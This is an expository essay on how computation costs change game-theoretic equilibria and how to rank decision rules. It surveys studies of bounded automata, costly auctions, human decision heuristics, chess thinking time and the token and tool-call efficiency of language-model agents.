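A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can raise its expected payoff by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. In ordinary game theory, where computing and randomising don't lower a player's payoff, every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, though the players may have to randomise.

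When ideal players know that the game has ten rounds, they defect in every one. No later round can reward cooperation in the tenth, so both defect there. Since they will defect in the tenth round whatever happens in the ninth, cooperating in the ninth brings no reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each player gets −30, while two Tit for Tat players get 30 each.

This differs from the single-agent case, where no program's net score could exceed the ideal agent's success. Against an opponent whose program is fixed, the ideal agent still does at least as well as any other. For example, it would score 32 against Tit for Tat by playing like Counter. But two limited agents can both do better against each other than two ideal agents. Halpern and Pass note that people in experiments often cooperate throughout, and that it is hard to call them irrational when they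 earn more than the supposedly rational players.

### Capping memory

Finite automata, which are programs with a fixed number of internal states, can model an agent facing nature. Game theorists also often use them to model limited players. Tit for Tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting, while Cooperator and Defector need one each.

A cap on states can make cooperation stable. Against Tit for Tat, a defection gains 2 immediately but loses 8 in the next round, unless it comes in the last round. A player can therefore beat constant cooperation only by defecting in the last round and no other, which takes enough states to count the rounds.

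While both players cooperate, an automaton receives the same input in every round. If it returned to an earlier state, it would go through the same states again and never defect. To cooperate nine times and then defect, it needs ten states. So if each player may use at least two states and at most nine, neither can do better against Tit for Tat than by playing Tit for Tat, which makes the pair an equilibrium.

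Abraham Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) shows that caps can be much larger than this and still allow cooperation. His later *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* gives a more general theorem. If the number of rounds and both caps are at least *n*, and at least one cap grows more slowly than exponentially in *n*, then as *n* increases, the possible equilibrium payoffs per round approach the full set of payoffs that are feasible (the players could reach them by some mixture of outcomes) and individually rational (each player gets at least as much as it could secure against hostile opponents).

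That set includes both 3 each for mutual cooperation and −3 each for mutual defection, so the theorem shows that limited players can cooperate in equilibrium, but not that they will. The strategies are also less natural than Tit for Tat. Halpern and Pass say the strategies make players act at random for a while and then remember what happened, which takes many states, and they doubt that this explains why people cooperate.

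Caps also affect games of pure conflict. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* (Neyman, 1995) reports that when one player has *n* states and the other has more, the extra memory brings almost no advantage in the long run if the larger number grows more slowly than exponentially in *n*, as *n*² does. The smaller player can pick a random sequence of *n* moves and repeat it, and the larger one cannot exploit the pattern. If the larger number grows like 3^*n*, the player with more states wins nearly every round, because it has room to keep guessing at the opponent's cycle until one guess probably fits. A tenfold advantage in memory may therefore not change the result of such a contest.

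### Charging for memory

Penalizing each state has a different effect from capping the number of states. In Rubinstein's *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1986), two players choose automata for a game that never ends. Each player wants the highest average payoff and prefers fewer states only when average payoffs are equal. Rubinstein also requires each automaton to remain the best choice throughout the game, not only at the start.

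Under these conditions, the players cannot keep cooperating. When both use Tit for Tat, the threat of retaliation deters them from defecting, so neither automaton ever uses the defecting state it needs to retaliate. Each player could save a state by switching to Cooperator, with no loss of payoff. But if one player did so, the other would do better by defecting.

Threats survive only if they use states that the automaton needs anyway. Rubinstein's payoffs are 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 3 and −1 when only one player defects. The players can take turns defecting while the other cooperates, for an average of 1 each. A player whose turn it is to defect keeps defecting until the opponent cooperates. The automaton's state for that turn earns the 3 and also punishes an opponent who refuses to cooperate, so it is used even when no punishment is needed. The only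 possible outcomes are mutual defection and patterns of this kind in which both players average more than 0.

The result depends on letting players drop states later in the game. Suppose two automata both defect in the first round, then cooperate, and return to the defecting state if the opponent defects again. At the start, neither player can drop a state without losing payoff, because each automaton uses both. But after the first round the defecting state is no longer in use, and each player would then prefer to drop it.

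Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, drop the requirement about later rounds and still find strong restrictions on what an equilibrium can look like. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2014) notes that the equilibrium payoffs are then only part of the feasible and individually rational set. This restriction comes from charging for computation, since Rubinstein notes that requiring finite automata alone still leaves an extensive set of equilibrium payoffs in the infinitely repeated game. When computation is capped but not charged for, players can keep threats they never use without lowering their payoffs, as long as the threats fit under the cap.

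A simulation in *Finite automata play repeated prisoners dilemma with information* supports the same conclusion. A population of automata that initially defected often came to cooperate as it evolved under a procedure modelled on natural selection. Cooperation broke down when automata were penalized for their size, but it survived a penalty that rose with how often they switched states. Two Tit for Tat automata that cooperate never switch states, so they can keep the threat to retaliate without incurring the second penalty.

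### Machine games and the cost of counting

Halpern and Pass extend their single-agent model to several players in what they call machine games. Each player chooses a program for a general-purpose computer. Player *i*'s utility is

u*ᵢ*(**t**, **a**, **c**)

where **t** lists every player's private information, **a** lists the actions their programs produce, and **c** lists the costs of running those programs. A player's score can therefore depend on a rival's computation as well as its own, for instance if all it wants is to finish first. As in the single-agent model, choosing a program is free.

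In their version of the ten-round game, a charge for memory protects cooperation. Each program receives the opponent's last move as an input, so Tit for Tat needs no memory of its own. A program like Counter has to keep track of the round number, for which it pays at least α. Payoffs also shrink with time, so that a payoff in round *m* counts only δ^*m* times its face value. The 2 that Counter gains in the last round, round *N*, is then worth 2δ^*N*. Counting does not pay if

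α ≥ 2δ^*N*

In that case, two players who use Tit for Tat are in equilibrium if δ is between 0.5 and 1 and the game has more than two rounds. Halpern and Pass need these conditions on δ and the number of rounds to rule out programs without memory that defect at random and sometimes happen to do so only in the last round. With δ = 0.9, memory has to cost at least 0.70 in a game of ten rounds but only 0.01 in a game of fifty.

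The same kind of charge destroyed cooperation in Rubinstein's model because he counts Tit for Tat as two states, so players switch to Cooperator, which carries a smaller charge. Halpern and Pass charge for neither program, so players have no reason to give up the threat to retaliate. Whether charging for memory helps or harms cooperation depends here on whether storing the opponent's last move counts as memory.

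If using memory lowers only one player's payoff, that player uses Tit for Tat in equilibrium and the other uses Counter. Over ten rounds without discounting, Tit for Tat would score 22 and Counter 32. Halpern and Pass suggest testing the explanation by showing players how many rounds remain. If people defect more when they don't have to count, that would suggest that counting takes mental effort.

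### Rock-paper-scissors without an equilibrium

Machine games need not have an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Without computation costs, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. Halpern and Pass suppose that a program that always makes the same move costs 1 and a program that randomises costs 2.

To prove that no equilibrium exists, suppose first that a player randomises in equilibrium. The expected payoff from randomising is a weighted average of the payoffs from rock, paper and scissors against the opponent's program. At least one of the three moves does as well as the average, and always making that move costs 1 less. The player would therefore gain by switching, so nobody randomises in equilibrium. That leaves pairs of fixed moves. If one player loses, it can gain by switching to the move that beats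 its opponent's. If they tie, either player can do so. Therefore, no equilibrium exists.

The proof works for any extra charge for randomness, however small, as long as the three fixed moves carry the same charge. But a small charge makes little practical difference. If both players randomise evenly, neither can gain more than the extra charge by switching to a fixed move. Game theorists call this an ε-equilibrium, where ε is the most anyone could gain by switching.

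Halpern and Pass also show that an exact equilibrium can fail to exist even when randomization itself is free. Suppose that the first 10,000 steps of computation are free and later ones are not. A program that tosses a fair coin at most *T* times can produce only probabilities of the form *m*/2^*T*, where *m* is a whole number, so it cannot produce the one third needed for an even mix. The players can come extremely close, but some fixed move will be a free reply that does at least as well, so again there is no exact equilibrium.

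Exact randomness may not be necessary against an opponent who also has computation costs. Halpern and Pass cite a study of professional tennis in which servers switched between left and right more often than they would by chance. To exploit this pattern, a receiver would have to work it out. If doing so let the receiver guess 51 per cent of serves correctly, with 1 point for a right guess and −1 for a wrong one, the gain over 100 serves would be 2 points. If the lost concentration would cost the receiver more than 2 points, the effort is not worthwhile. The server's pattern therefore only has to look random to someone with the receiver's computation costs, which is how cryptographers define a pseudorandom sequence.

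Halpern and Pass prove that equilibria do exist when randomising is free, meaning that a program that randomly picks another program and runs it costs only as much as the one it picks. Their theorem lets players choose at random from a finite set of programs that do not themselves randomise. The players' private information must also take finitely many forms, and a computer must be able to calculate the game's probabilities and utilities to any desired accuracy. Choosing a program is then an ordinary finite game, which has an equilibrium. The rest of the proof shows that some equilibrium uses probabilities a program can reproduce by tossing coins, with no fixed limit on the number of tosses.

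### When each strategy has its own price

Ben-Sasson and colleagues assign each strategy a cost and subtract it from the payoff, as in the chess match. A mixed strategy costs the average of the strategies it mixes, so randomising adds no cost of its own. If rock, paper and scissors all cost 1, an even mix also costs 1 and remains an equilibrium.

Ben-Sasson and colleagues prove more than that an equilibrium exists for two-player games in which the payoffs always add up to the same total before costs. After costs, the total varies with how much the players spend on computation, so the standard theory doesn't apply directly. They get around this by imagining that each player pays its computation cost to the opponent, which makes the total constant again. The payment a player receives depends only on the opponent's strategy, which the player can't change, so the best replies, and therefore the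 equilibria, stay the same.

It follows that simple learning leads to equilibrium. For example, each player can repeatedly choose the best reply to the mix of strategies its opponent has used so far. The method also makes equilibria easy to calculate. Suppose that rock and scissors are free but paper costs 0.3:

| Move | Share of play in equilibrium | Success | Cost | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
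| Rock | 43.3% | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Paper | 33.3% | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Scissors | 23.3% | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

Charging players for choosing paper in rock-paper-scissors makes rock more common and scissors less common, but not paper itself, until paper wins often enough to offset the charge.

Ben-Sasson and colleagues' other result concerns potential games. In these games, when one player changes strategy, a single quantity called the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. One example is commuters choosing routes through a congested city. Ben-Sasson and colleagues suppose that drivers also dislike complicated routes, and give each driver a cost equal to the square of the number of turns. Subtracting all the players' costs from the old potential gives a potential for the new game. If players switch to better strategies one at a time, the new potential keeps rising,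 and because there are finitely many combinations of strategies, the process must stop at an equilibrium.

That equilibrium needs no randomness, so it would still hold even with Halpern and Pass's extra cost for randomising. A player who has no better fixed strategy cannot gain by paying more to randomise among several. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, every equilibrium without costs involves randomising, so adding the extra cost leaves the game with no equilibrium.

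The models also differ in what a cost may depend on. Ben-Sasson and colleagues require each player's cost to depend only on that player's own strategy. If the chess players rented computers and paid for the time they used, White's bill would depend on how long Black's program kept the game going, and the theorems would no longer apply. Halpern and Pass allow costs that depend on other players' strategies, but they do not show that learning leads to equilibrium.

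### Paying to learn what an item is worth

In a second-price (Vickrey) auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder who knows how much they value the item should bid exactly that amount. If they bid less, they can lose the item when its price is below their value, and if they bid more, they can win it at a price above their value. Bidding truthfully is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is at least as good as any other strategy whatever the rivals do.

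Larson and Sandholm (2001), in *Costly Valuation Computation in Auctions*, consider bidders who must compute their values. A delivery company bidding for a contract, for example, has to plan its routes before it knows what the job would cost. Sandholm had earlier shown that when this computation has a cost, the second-price auction no longer has a dominant strategy, because how much a bidder should compute can depend on the other bidders.

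Suppose an item is equally likely to be worth 20 or 100 to a bidder, who can pay 10 to compute its value. A bidder who doesn't compute should bid the average, 60. The table shows the expected net score with and without computing against three possible rival bids.

| Highest rival bid | Bid 60 without computing | Compute, then bid the value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 40 |
| 50 | 10 | 15 |
| 90 | 0 | −5 |

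Computing the item's value is worthwhile only when the highest rival bid is between 40 and 80. Below that range, the bidder should take the item even without knowing its value. Above it, the gain from winning would be too small to cover the cost of computing the value.

The bidder may therefore want to know the rival's value before computing its own. Suppose a single rival is equally likely to value the item at 50 or 90 and bids truthfully. The bidder averages 5 whether it always computes its own value or never does. If it can work out the rival's value at a cost of 1, it can compute its own only when the rival's is 50, and it then averages ½ × 15 + ½ × 0 − 1 = 6.5.

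Larson and Sandholm call this "strong strategic computation". They report that it can happen in equilibrium in second-price auctions when bidders can't predict how their computations will turn out. It can also happen in English auctions, in which bidders openly raise their bids, because a bidder may compute a rival's value to decide whether to drop out early without computing its own. But if at most one bidder faces this unpredictability, each bidder in an English auction still has a dominant strategy.

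Strategic computation does not occur in single-item second-price and English auctions if computation is free but limited, so a cap on computation again leads to different behaviour from a charge for it. In first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, even ideal bidders have reason to speculate about their rivals, and strategic computation can occur under either a cap or a charge.

Computing a rival's value helps the bidder who does it but produces only information that the rival already has or could work out, so Larson and Sandholm regard it as waste. One possible remedy is for the auction designer to ask all bidders to report everything they know and then act on their behalf. In ordinary game theory, the revelation principle guarantees that such a scheme can reproduce any equilibrium, but Halpern and Pass show that the guarantee fails when reporting has a cost. In their example,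 two players hold long binary numbers that are either identical or agree in at most *k* places. A mediator can tell which is true if each player sends *k* + 1 digits, while sending the whole number would cost more than the answer is worth.

### What a ranking can mean among rivals

When the opponents' programs are fixed, they are part of the environment. An assessor can weight the agent's payoff against each kind of opponent by how often the agent will meet it, subtract computation costs, and rank the agent's candidate programs as in any other set of situations. This suits an operator who knows the competition and whose own choice of program has too little effect to change it.

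In a tournament, the entrants are the population, so the organiser's choice of entrants sets the weights. Tit for Tat did very well in Robert Axelrod's tournaments for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Among the four programs in the earlier table, Counter scores highest before costs are deducted, but a charge of more than 1.5 a game for counting puts Tit for Tat ahead. Entering more copies of a weak program can also decide which strong one wins. Suppose the entrants are one Tit for Tat, one Defector and three copies of Cooperator, and each program plays all five entrants, including a copy of itself. Defector then scores 98 in total and Tit for Tat scores 88.

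Equilibrium accounts for opponents who change their programs in response, but it is a poor basis for ranking programs. It may not exist, as in rock-paper-scissors with costly randomness, or there may be several with very different payoffs, as with capped automata. When players mix programs in equilibrium, all the programs a player uses have the same net score, because otherwise the player would drop the worse ones. In the example where paper costs 0.3, rock, paper and scissors all score −0.1.

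A program can rank first in an equilibrium population and still be a bad choice if everyone adopts it. When all opponents play Tit for Tat, Cooperator also scores 30 but uses one fewer state, so it ranks first once computation is counted. If everyone switched to Cooperator, Defector would score 50. A ranking at equilibrium shows what one player could gain by changing alone, while a tournament with varied entrants is better at exposing programs that rely on others to deter defection.

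The most useful way to compare agents is probably to report the full table of head-to-head results and list computation costs separately. Readers can then apply their own mix of opponents and their own prices for computation, and check whether any program is best against every opponent, as A was for White and B for Black.

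## What measured comparisons have found

Researchers have measured both success and effort for decision rules, people and language-model agents, and most of them report the two separately.

### Counting the steps in a decision rule

Suppose a person has to choose one of several gambles, and what each pays depends on which of several outcomes occurs. One rule is to calculate every gamble's expected value and take the highest. Another is to look only at the most likely outcome and take the gamble that pays most if it occurs. Johnson and Payne compared six such rules by simulation in *Effort and Accuracy in Choice*, a 1984 report that became a journal article in 1985.

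To measure effort, they broke each rule down into elementary operations, such as reading a number, moving attention to the next one, adding, multiplying, comparing and eliminating an option. A rule's effort is the total number of operations it uses. For each payoff, the expected-value rule reads the payoff, moves to its probability, reads that, multiplies the two, adds the result to a running total and moves on, which makes six operations. The averages that Johnson and Payne report fit the formula

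operations = *A* × (6*O* + 3)

where *A* is the number of gambles and *O* the number of outcomes. The rule therefore takes 30 operations for two gambles with two outcomes each, and 408 for eight gambles with eight outcomes.

Counting all operations equally is a simplification, because multiplying takes longer than reading. Johnson and Payne compared equal counts with timings from earlier experiments, which suggest about 0.3 seconds to read or compare numbers, 0.23 to move attention, 0.9 to add and 1.2 to multiply. The two measures of effort had a correlation of 0.97, but they can show different savings. The expected-value rule takes six operations and about 3.2 seconds per payoff. A rule that reads a payoff, compares it with another and moves on takes three operations and about 0.8 seconds, so it saves half the operations but three quarters of the time.

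Johnson and Payne wrote each rule to use as few operations as possible, so their counts are minimum estimates of the operations a person would need. *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice* (Bettman, Johnson and Payne, 1989) later proposed a model of mental effort based on the same kind of count.

For accuracy, they used a scale that runs from random choice to the best choice:

relative accuracy = (value of the rule's choice − average value of a random choice) / (highest value − average value of a random choice)

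If the best gamble is worth 700, a random choice averages 500 and the rule picks a gamble worth 660, the rule scores 160/200, or 0.8. A count of how often a rule finds the best gamble would score this near miss as 0.

### Which rule comes first

Johnson and Payne ran each rule on 200 random problems in each of 36 conditions. When the outcomes had similar probabilities and the choice could include clearly inferior gambles, a rule that ignored probabilities and added up the payoffs picked the best gamble about 75 per cent of the time, and its relative accuracy was almost 0.9. When the probabilities were further apart, its accuracy fell sharply and the rule that used only the most likely outcome did best. The adding rule did worse there because it counts all payoffs equally, even if one of four outcomes has a probability of 97 per cent and the others have 1 per cent each.

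The simple rules looked better than they were because the choices included dominated gambles, which almost any rule avoids, however it weights the outcomes. After Johnson and Payne removed these gambles, every simple rule except the one based on the most likely outcome did little better than chance.

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, an early version of an article they published in 1988, extended the comparison to ten rules and 288 conditions. In these problems, every option has the same attributes and each attribute has a weight. A person choosing a flat might give most weight to rent, less to size and least to the view. The main rules work as follows:

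- Weighted adding multiplies each attribute's value by its weight, adds up the results and takes the option with the highest total.
- Equal weighting adds up the values without the weights.
- Lexicographic choice takes the option that is best on the most important attribute, and looks at the next attribute only if there is a tie.
- Elimination by aspects discards every option below a cutoff on the most important attribute, then does the same with the next attribute until one option remains.

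With no time limit, the results were:

| Rule | Conditions | Relative accuracy | Operations compared with weighted adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted adding | All | 1.00 | 100% |
| Equal weighting | Similar weights, dominated options possible | 0.89 | About 50% |
| Lexicographic choice | Weights far apart | 0.90 | About 40% |
| Elimination by aspects | Average over all conditions | About 0.65 | About 53% |

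Weighted adding took 160 operations on average. When weights are far apart, lexicographic choice takes about 96 fewer operations, but its accuracy is 0.10 lower on a scale where the gap between a random choice and the best one is 1. If we subtract a fixed amount from accuracy for each operation, weighted adding therefore has the higher net score only when that amount is less than about 0.001.

In the earlier simulation, the spread of the probabilities and the presence of dominated gambles changed the ranking of the rules by changing their accuracy, and had almost no effect on how many operations they used. The number of gambles mainly affected the number of operations. Going from two gambles to eight added 186 operations to the expected-value rule, 130 to the rule that added up payoffs, and 42 to a version of elimination by aspects.

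Payne and colleagues also limited the number of operations to 150, 100 or 50. With a limit of 50, the relative accuracy of weighted adding fell from 1.00 to about 0.2 in problems with similar weights and no dominated options. The accuracy of elimination by aspects fell much less, from 0.69 to 0.56 on average, and this rule was the most accurate in three of the four combinations of weights and dominated options.

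Weighted adding fails here because it evaluates each option fully before starting on the next. At six operations per value, an option with eight attributes takes about 50 operations. With eight such options, the rule may have time to evaluate only one, and choosing that one is no better than choosing at random. Elimination by aspects starts by checking every option on the most important attribute. A rule that eliminated options until three or fewer remained, then used weighted adding, was usually more accurate than elimination alone but less accurate under the tightest limit.

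These limits act as computation budgets. *When time is money* describes a later simulation that penalized delay instead, and lexicographic choice again did very well.

The simulations leave out part of the effort. Payne and colleagues chose the cutoffs for elimination by aspects after a trial run, and the rule's score doesn't include the effort of finding them. No score includes the effort of noticing whether the weights are similar and choosing a rule to match, which is like the two steps Switcher takes to recognise a question.

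People do seem to change rules to suit the problem. In two experiments, Payne and colleagues used a computer to record which information participants looked at before choosing. Participants changed their rules in response to time pressure and the spread of the weights, largely in the directions the simulation favoured. In *The Adaptive Decision Maker*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1993) developed this into a general account of how people balance effort and accuracy.

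### When simple rules predict better

With no time limit, no rule in these simulations can beat weighted adding, because weighted adding defines the right answer. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer claims that simple rules can predict better than complex ones even when effort is not counted. In *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022) connect this "less-is-more" effect with findings that simpler regression models can outperform more complex ones, and they list scarce or noisy data among the explanations.

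The two lines of research differ in whether the complex rule is given the true weights. Payne and colleagues gave them to weighted adding, whereas a forecaster usually has to estimate them from past cases. Suppose a chain of shops sells an average of 50 umbrellas a week per branch, and the manager wants to estimate the average for one branch. That branch's true average is 52, and its weekly sales have a standard deviation of 6. After four weeks, the average of the branch's own sales has an expected squared error of 36/4 = 9. Using the chain's average of 50 gives a squared error of only 2² = 4, even though it uses no information about the branch. The two methods have the same expected error after nine weeks, and after that the branch's own average is more accurate.

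The chain average does better early on because its estimates are better, not because it takes less work. An assessor can separate the two advantages by setting the penalty for computation to zero. If the simple rule still leads, saving effort doesn't explain its lead.

The simple rule outperforms one particular complex method, but not the ideal agent. Suppose branches differ from the chain average with a standard deviation of 2. After four weeks, the best estimate gives the branch's own record about 31 per cent of the weight and the chain average the rest. Its squared error averages about 2.8 over all branches, lower than that of either method alone.

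### People who pay for information

Krueger and colleagues had a computer search for good decision rules instead of choosing the rules themselves. Their task offers six gambles, each with four possible outcomes. Participants see each outcome's probability, but all 24 payoffs are hidden. Each click reveals one payoff for a fee of 0 to 8 points, depending on the condition. The net score is the chosen gamble's payoff minus the fees.

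The machine treated each click as an action and looked for the sequence of clicks with the highest expected net score. It did this for 50 conditions that differed in the fee, the spread of the payoffs and how unequal the probabilities were. It found four main strategies. The first opens nearly everything, as weighted adding does. The second opens all six payoffs for the most likely outcome. Krueger and colleagues consider the other two new. The third opens payoffs for the most likely outcome until it finds one that is high enough, and the fourth follows up the most promising gambles by opening their payoffs for the second most likely outcome.

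At 8 points a click, the total fee is 192 points for opening everything, 48 for opening the payoffs for the most likely outcome, and 16 for stopping after two clicks. The machine's results show which payoffs are worth leaving closed at each fee, whereas an ideal agent that faced no fee would open every relevant one.

The researchers then gave the same task to 2,368 people, who each made 20 choices. People used the same four strategies and changed them with the conditions in much the same way as the machine did. They opened fewer payoffs when clicks cost more and more when the stakes were higher. When one outcome was much more likely than the others, they more often opened all its payoffs and ignored the rest.

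Even so, people earned only 57.1 per cent as many points as the machine, and they made 3.8 fewer clicks per choice on average. Krueger and colleagues divide the gap into four parts:

| Source of the gap | Share |
|---|---|
| Choosing the wrong strategy for the problem | 63.0% |
| Hidden costs of clicking, such as effort | 23.0% |
| Carrying out the right strategy imperfectly | 7.2% |
| Choosing a worse gamble than the revealed payoffs justify | 6.8% |

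More than half of the largest part of the gap came from people who gambled without opening any payoff when they should have opened some. This mistake accounts for 37.2 per cent of the whole gap, so if the parts simply add up, correcting it alone would raise people's earnings from 57 to about 73 per cent of the machine's.

Whether gambling at random is always a mistake depends on costs that the experiment doesn't measure. The fee covers information, but the machine's score includes no charge for moving the mouse or working out averages. To estimate these hidden costs, Krueger and colleagues added a charge per click that made the machine open as many payoffs as people did on average. Someone who found clicking much more tiresome than average might sensibly gamble at random, and this method would count part of that person's hidden cost as a mistake. The experiment gives good evidence that people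 adjust their effort in the right direction, but it can't establish how far they fall short.

### Chess players who think for longer

Outside the laboratory, people decide for themselves how long to think. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, studied 106,391 moves by professional chess players in tournaments between 2014 and 2017. They used a chess engine much stronger than any human to measure, in pawns, how far each move fell short of the best one.

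They also gave every position to a restricted version of the engine, which was about as strong as the players. This served as a bounded benchmark in place of an ideal one. If a player's move loses 0.19 of a pawn and the restricted engine's move loses 0.05, the player has done worse than the benchmark. In 60 per cent of positions, the player and the restricted engine did equally well.

Strittmatter and colleagues estimate that faster moves depart from the benchmark less often, although they write the opposite in their abstract. Each extra minute spent on a move is associated with a 2.2 percentage point increase in the chance of a departure, of which about 0.7 points are departures for the better and 1.5 are for the worse. Faster moves are therefore also associated with better performance relative to the benchmark.

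This doesn't show that thinking longer makes moves worse, because players tend to think longer in difficult positions, where mistakes are more likely. The analysis compares moves by the same player in the same game, which rules out explanations based on players' general ability but not on the difficulty of the position. Suppose a player finds the best move in an easy position 90 per cent of the time after one minute. In a hard position, the player finds it 40 per cent of the time after one minute and 60 per cent of the time after ten. If the player spends one minute on easy positions and ten on hard ones, the slow moves will be less accurate than the fast ones, even though the extra thinking improved them.

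Strittmatter and colleagues try to correct for difficulty by including the time the strong engine needs to search a position to a fixed depth. A position that an engine searches quickly can still be hard for a person, so the correction is probably incomplete. To settle the question, an experimenter would have to randomly assign players different thinking times in comparable positions.

The data also suggest how a minute of thought affects later moves in the game. For moves with the same thinking time, an extra hour left on the clock is associated with a rise of about 10 percentage points in the share of departures for the better minus the share for the worse. If that relationship is causal, using a minute now lowers this difference by about 0.17 points on each later move, which over 30 moves adds up to the equivalent of 5 points on a single move. This estimate has the same weakness as the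 other one, because players who are short of time may have used it on difficult positions.

Strittmatter and colleagues think experience and intuition probably explain why fast moves do well, but they consider the mechanism unsettled. Players may also depart from the engine's choice because they expect their opponent to make a particular mistake.

### Language-model agents that do more than the task needs

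A language-model agent carries out a task by calling tools, for example to search files, edit them and run tests. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, measure how much such an agent spends beyond what the task requires. They combine four quantities into one cost:

*C* = seconds + 0.02 × tokens + 0.5 × tool calls + 1.5 × files read in full

Tokens are the short pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. If *C*_min is the cost of the cheapest reliable way to do the task, the waste is

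(*C* − *C*_min) / *C*_min

An agent with a score of 0 uses no unnecessary effort, and one with a score of 4 uses five times the effort it needs. This yardstick is more useful for comparing effort than an ideal agent that uses none, because it includes the work the task requires. The comparison still somewhat favors the yardstick, since the sequence of actions that takes the least effort comes from someone who already knows how far the necessary changes extend. An agent has to find that out, so it may be unable to reach zero.

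The main comparison is a simulation of 121 software edits. Yin and Feng wrote the agent programs by hand and gave all of them the same ability to make an edit once they had seen the relevant text. The programs differ only in what they look at:

| Program | Method | Tasks solved | Tool calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Context-First | Reads every file before editing | 100% | 15.9 | 122.85 |
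| Adaptive Retrieval | Reads the files that a search finds and follows their links to others | 100% | 6.6 | 22.08 |
| E3 | Estimates the size of the task, tries a small edit and looks further if a check fails | 100% | 7.6 | 18.55 |
| Fixed ReAct | Always searches, edits and tests in the same way | 66.9% | 5.7 | 17.16 |

Max-Context-First solves more tasks than Fixed ReAct but costs about 106 units more per task. If we subtract cost from the value of the tasks solved, Max-Context-First ranks above Fixed ReAct only when a solved task is worth more than about 319 units. E3 solves every task and costs only 1.39 units more per task than Fixed ReAct, so it ranks above Fixed ReAct once a solved task is worth more than about 4 units.

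Yin and Feng's E3 costs 85 per cent less than Max-Context-First, but they built that program as a worst case. E3 costs 16 per cent less than Adaptive Retrieval. Adaptive Retrieval makes fewer tool calls than E3, so an operator who paid only for tool calls would prefer it.

Whether E3 or Adaptive Retrieval uses less computation also depends on the mix of tasks. E3 uses about 45 per cent less on edits to a single file and 43 per cent less on edits to a few files. Adaptive Retrieval uses less on changes that affect a whole project, because E3 often starts with too small an edit and has to try again. The averages imply that Adaptive Retrieval would use less overall if these large changes made up more than about 57 per cent of the tasks, compared with a third in the simulation.

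Yin and Feng also tested three sets of instructions with a real model, GPT-4o, which was about two years old by then. The agent made five kinds of change to an existing software library, with three runs of each. One version told it to read everything first, one described an ordinary ReAct loop and one described E3:

| Instructions | Runs solved | Tokens per run | Seconds per run | Tokens per solved run |
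|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything first | 12 of 15 | 98,611 | 192.3 | About 123,300 |
| ReAct | 15 of 15 | 83,878 | 165.9 | 83,878 |
| E3 | 14 of 15 | 80,503 | 157.6 | About 86,300 |

E3 uses the fewest tokens per run, but ReAct uses the fewest per solved run. They differ in success by only one run, which the model's provider cut off for using too many tokens in a minute. Their order on tokens per run also depends on one of the five tasks, in which E3 used about 76,000 tokens and ReAct about 116,000. Without that task, ReAct would average about 75,700 tokens per run and E3 about 81,600.

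The test gives somewhat better evidence against reading everything first, which came last on all four measures. It also shows that the simulation exaggerates how wasteful that strategy is. Max-Context-First read 8.5 files per task on average in the simulation, but GPT-4o usually read between one and four in the test, even when instructed to read everything. The test had fifteen runs on an old model, so it can't show how newer agents would rank.

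### Why money, tokens and time give different orders

Yin and Feng's formula adds seconds to tokens at a fixed rate. Users of commercial models often want the cost in money instead, and the choice of unit can change how agents rank. Suppose three agents solve the same tasks equally often. Reader reads 100,000 tokens and writes 2,000. Thinker reads 10,000 and writes 10,000. Team makes five attempts in parallel, each reading 20,000 tokens and writing 1,000, and keeps the best.

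In this invented example, the provider charges $1 per million tokens read and $20 per million tokens written. The model reads 10,000 tokens a second and writes 100 a second, and choosing the best of Team's attempts takes no extra time or tokens.

| Agent | Tokens | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 102,000 | $0.14 | 30 seconds |
| Thinker | 20,000 | $0.21 | 101 seconds |
| Team | 105,000 | $0.20 | 12 seconds |

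Thinker uses the fewest tokens, but half of them are the expensive kind. Reader is the cheapest because it writes little. Team uses the most tokens but is the fastest because its attempts run in parallel. Actual times also depend on how busy the provider is, and Yin and Feng caution that this affects their own timings.

A price change can alter how the agents rank on cost even if they behave the same way. If the price of written tokens drops from $20 to $5 per million, Reader costs $0.11, Thinker $0.06 and Team about $0.13, so Thinker goes from the most expensive to the cheapest. Thinker becomes cheaper than Reader once the price of written tokens falls below $11.25 per million.

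A leaderboard that gives only a score and a cost in dollars goes out of date whenever a provider changes its prices. Counting an agent's moves, as ARC-AGI-3 does, avoids this problem but leaves out the computation between moves. If a leaderboard also lists the tokens each agent read and wrote, with the date and the prices used, anyone can recalculate the ranking at current prices without running the agents again.
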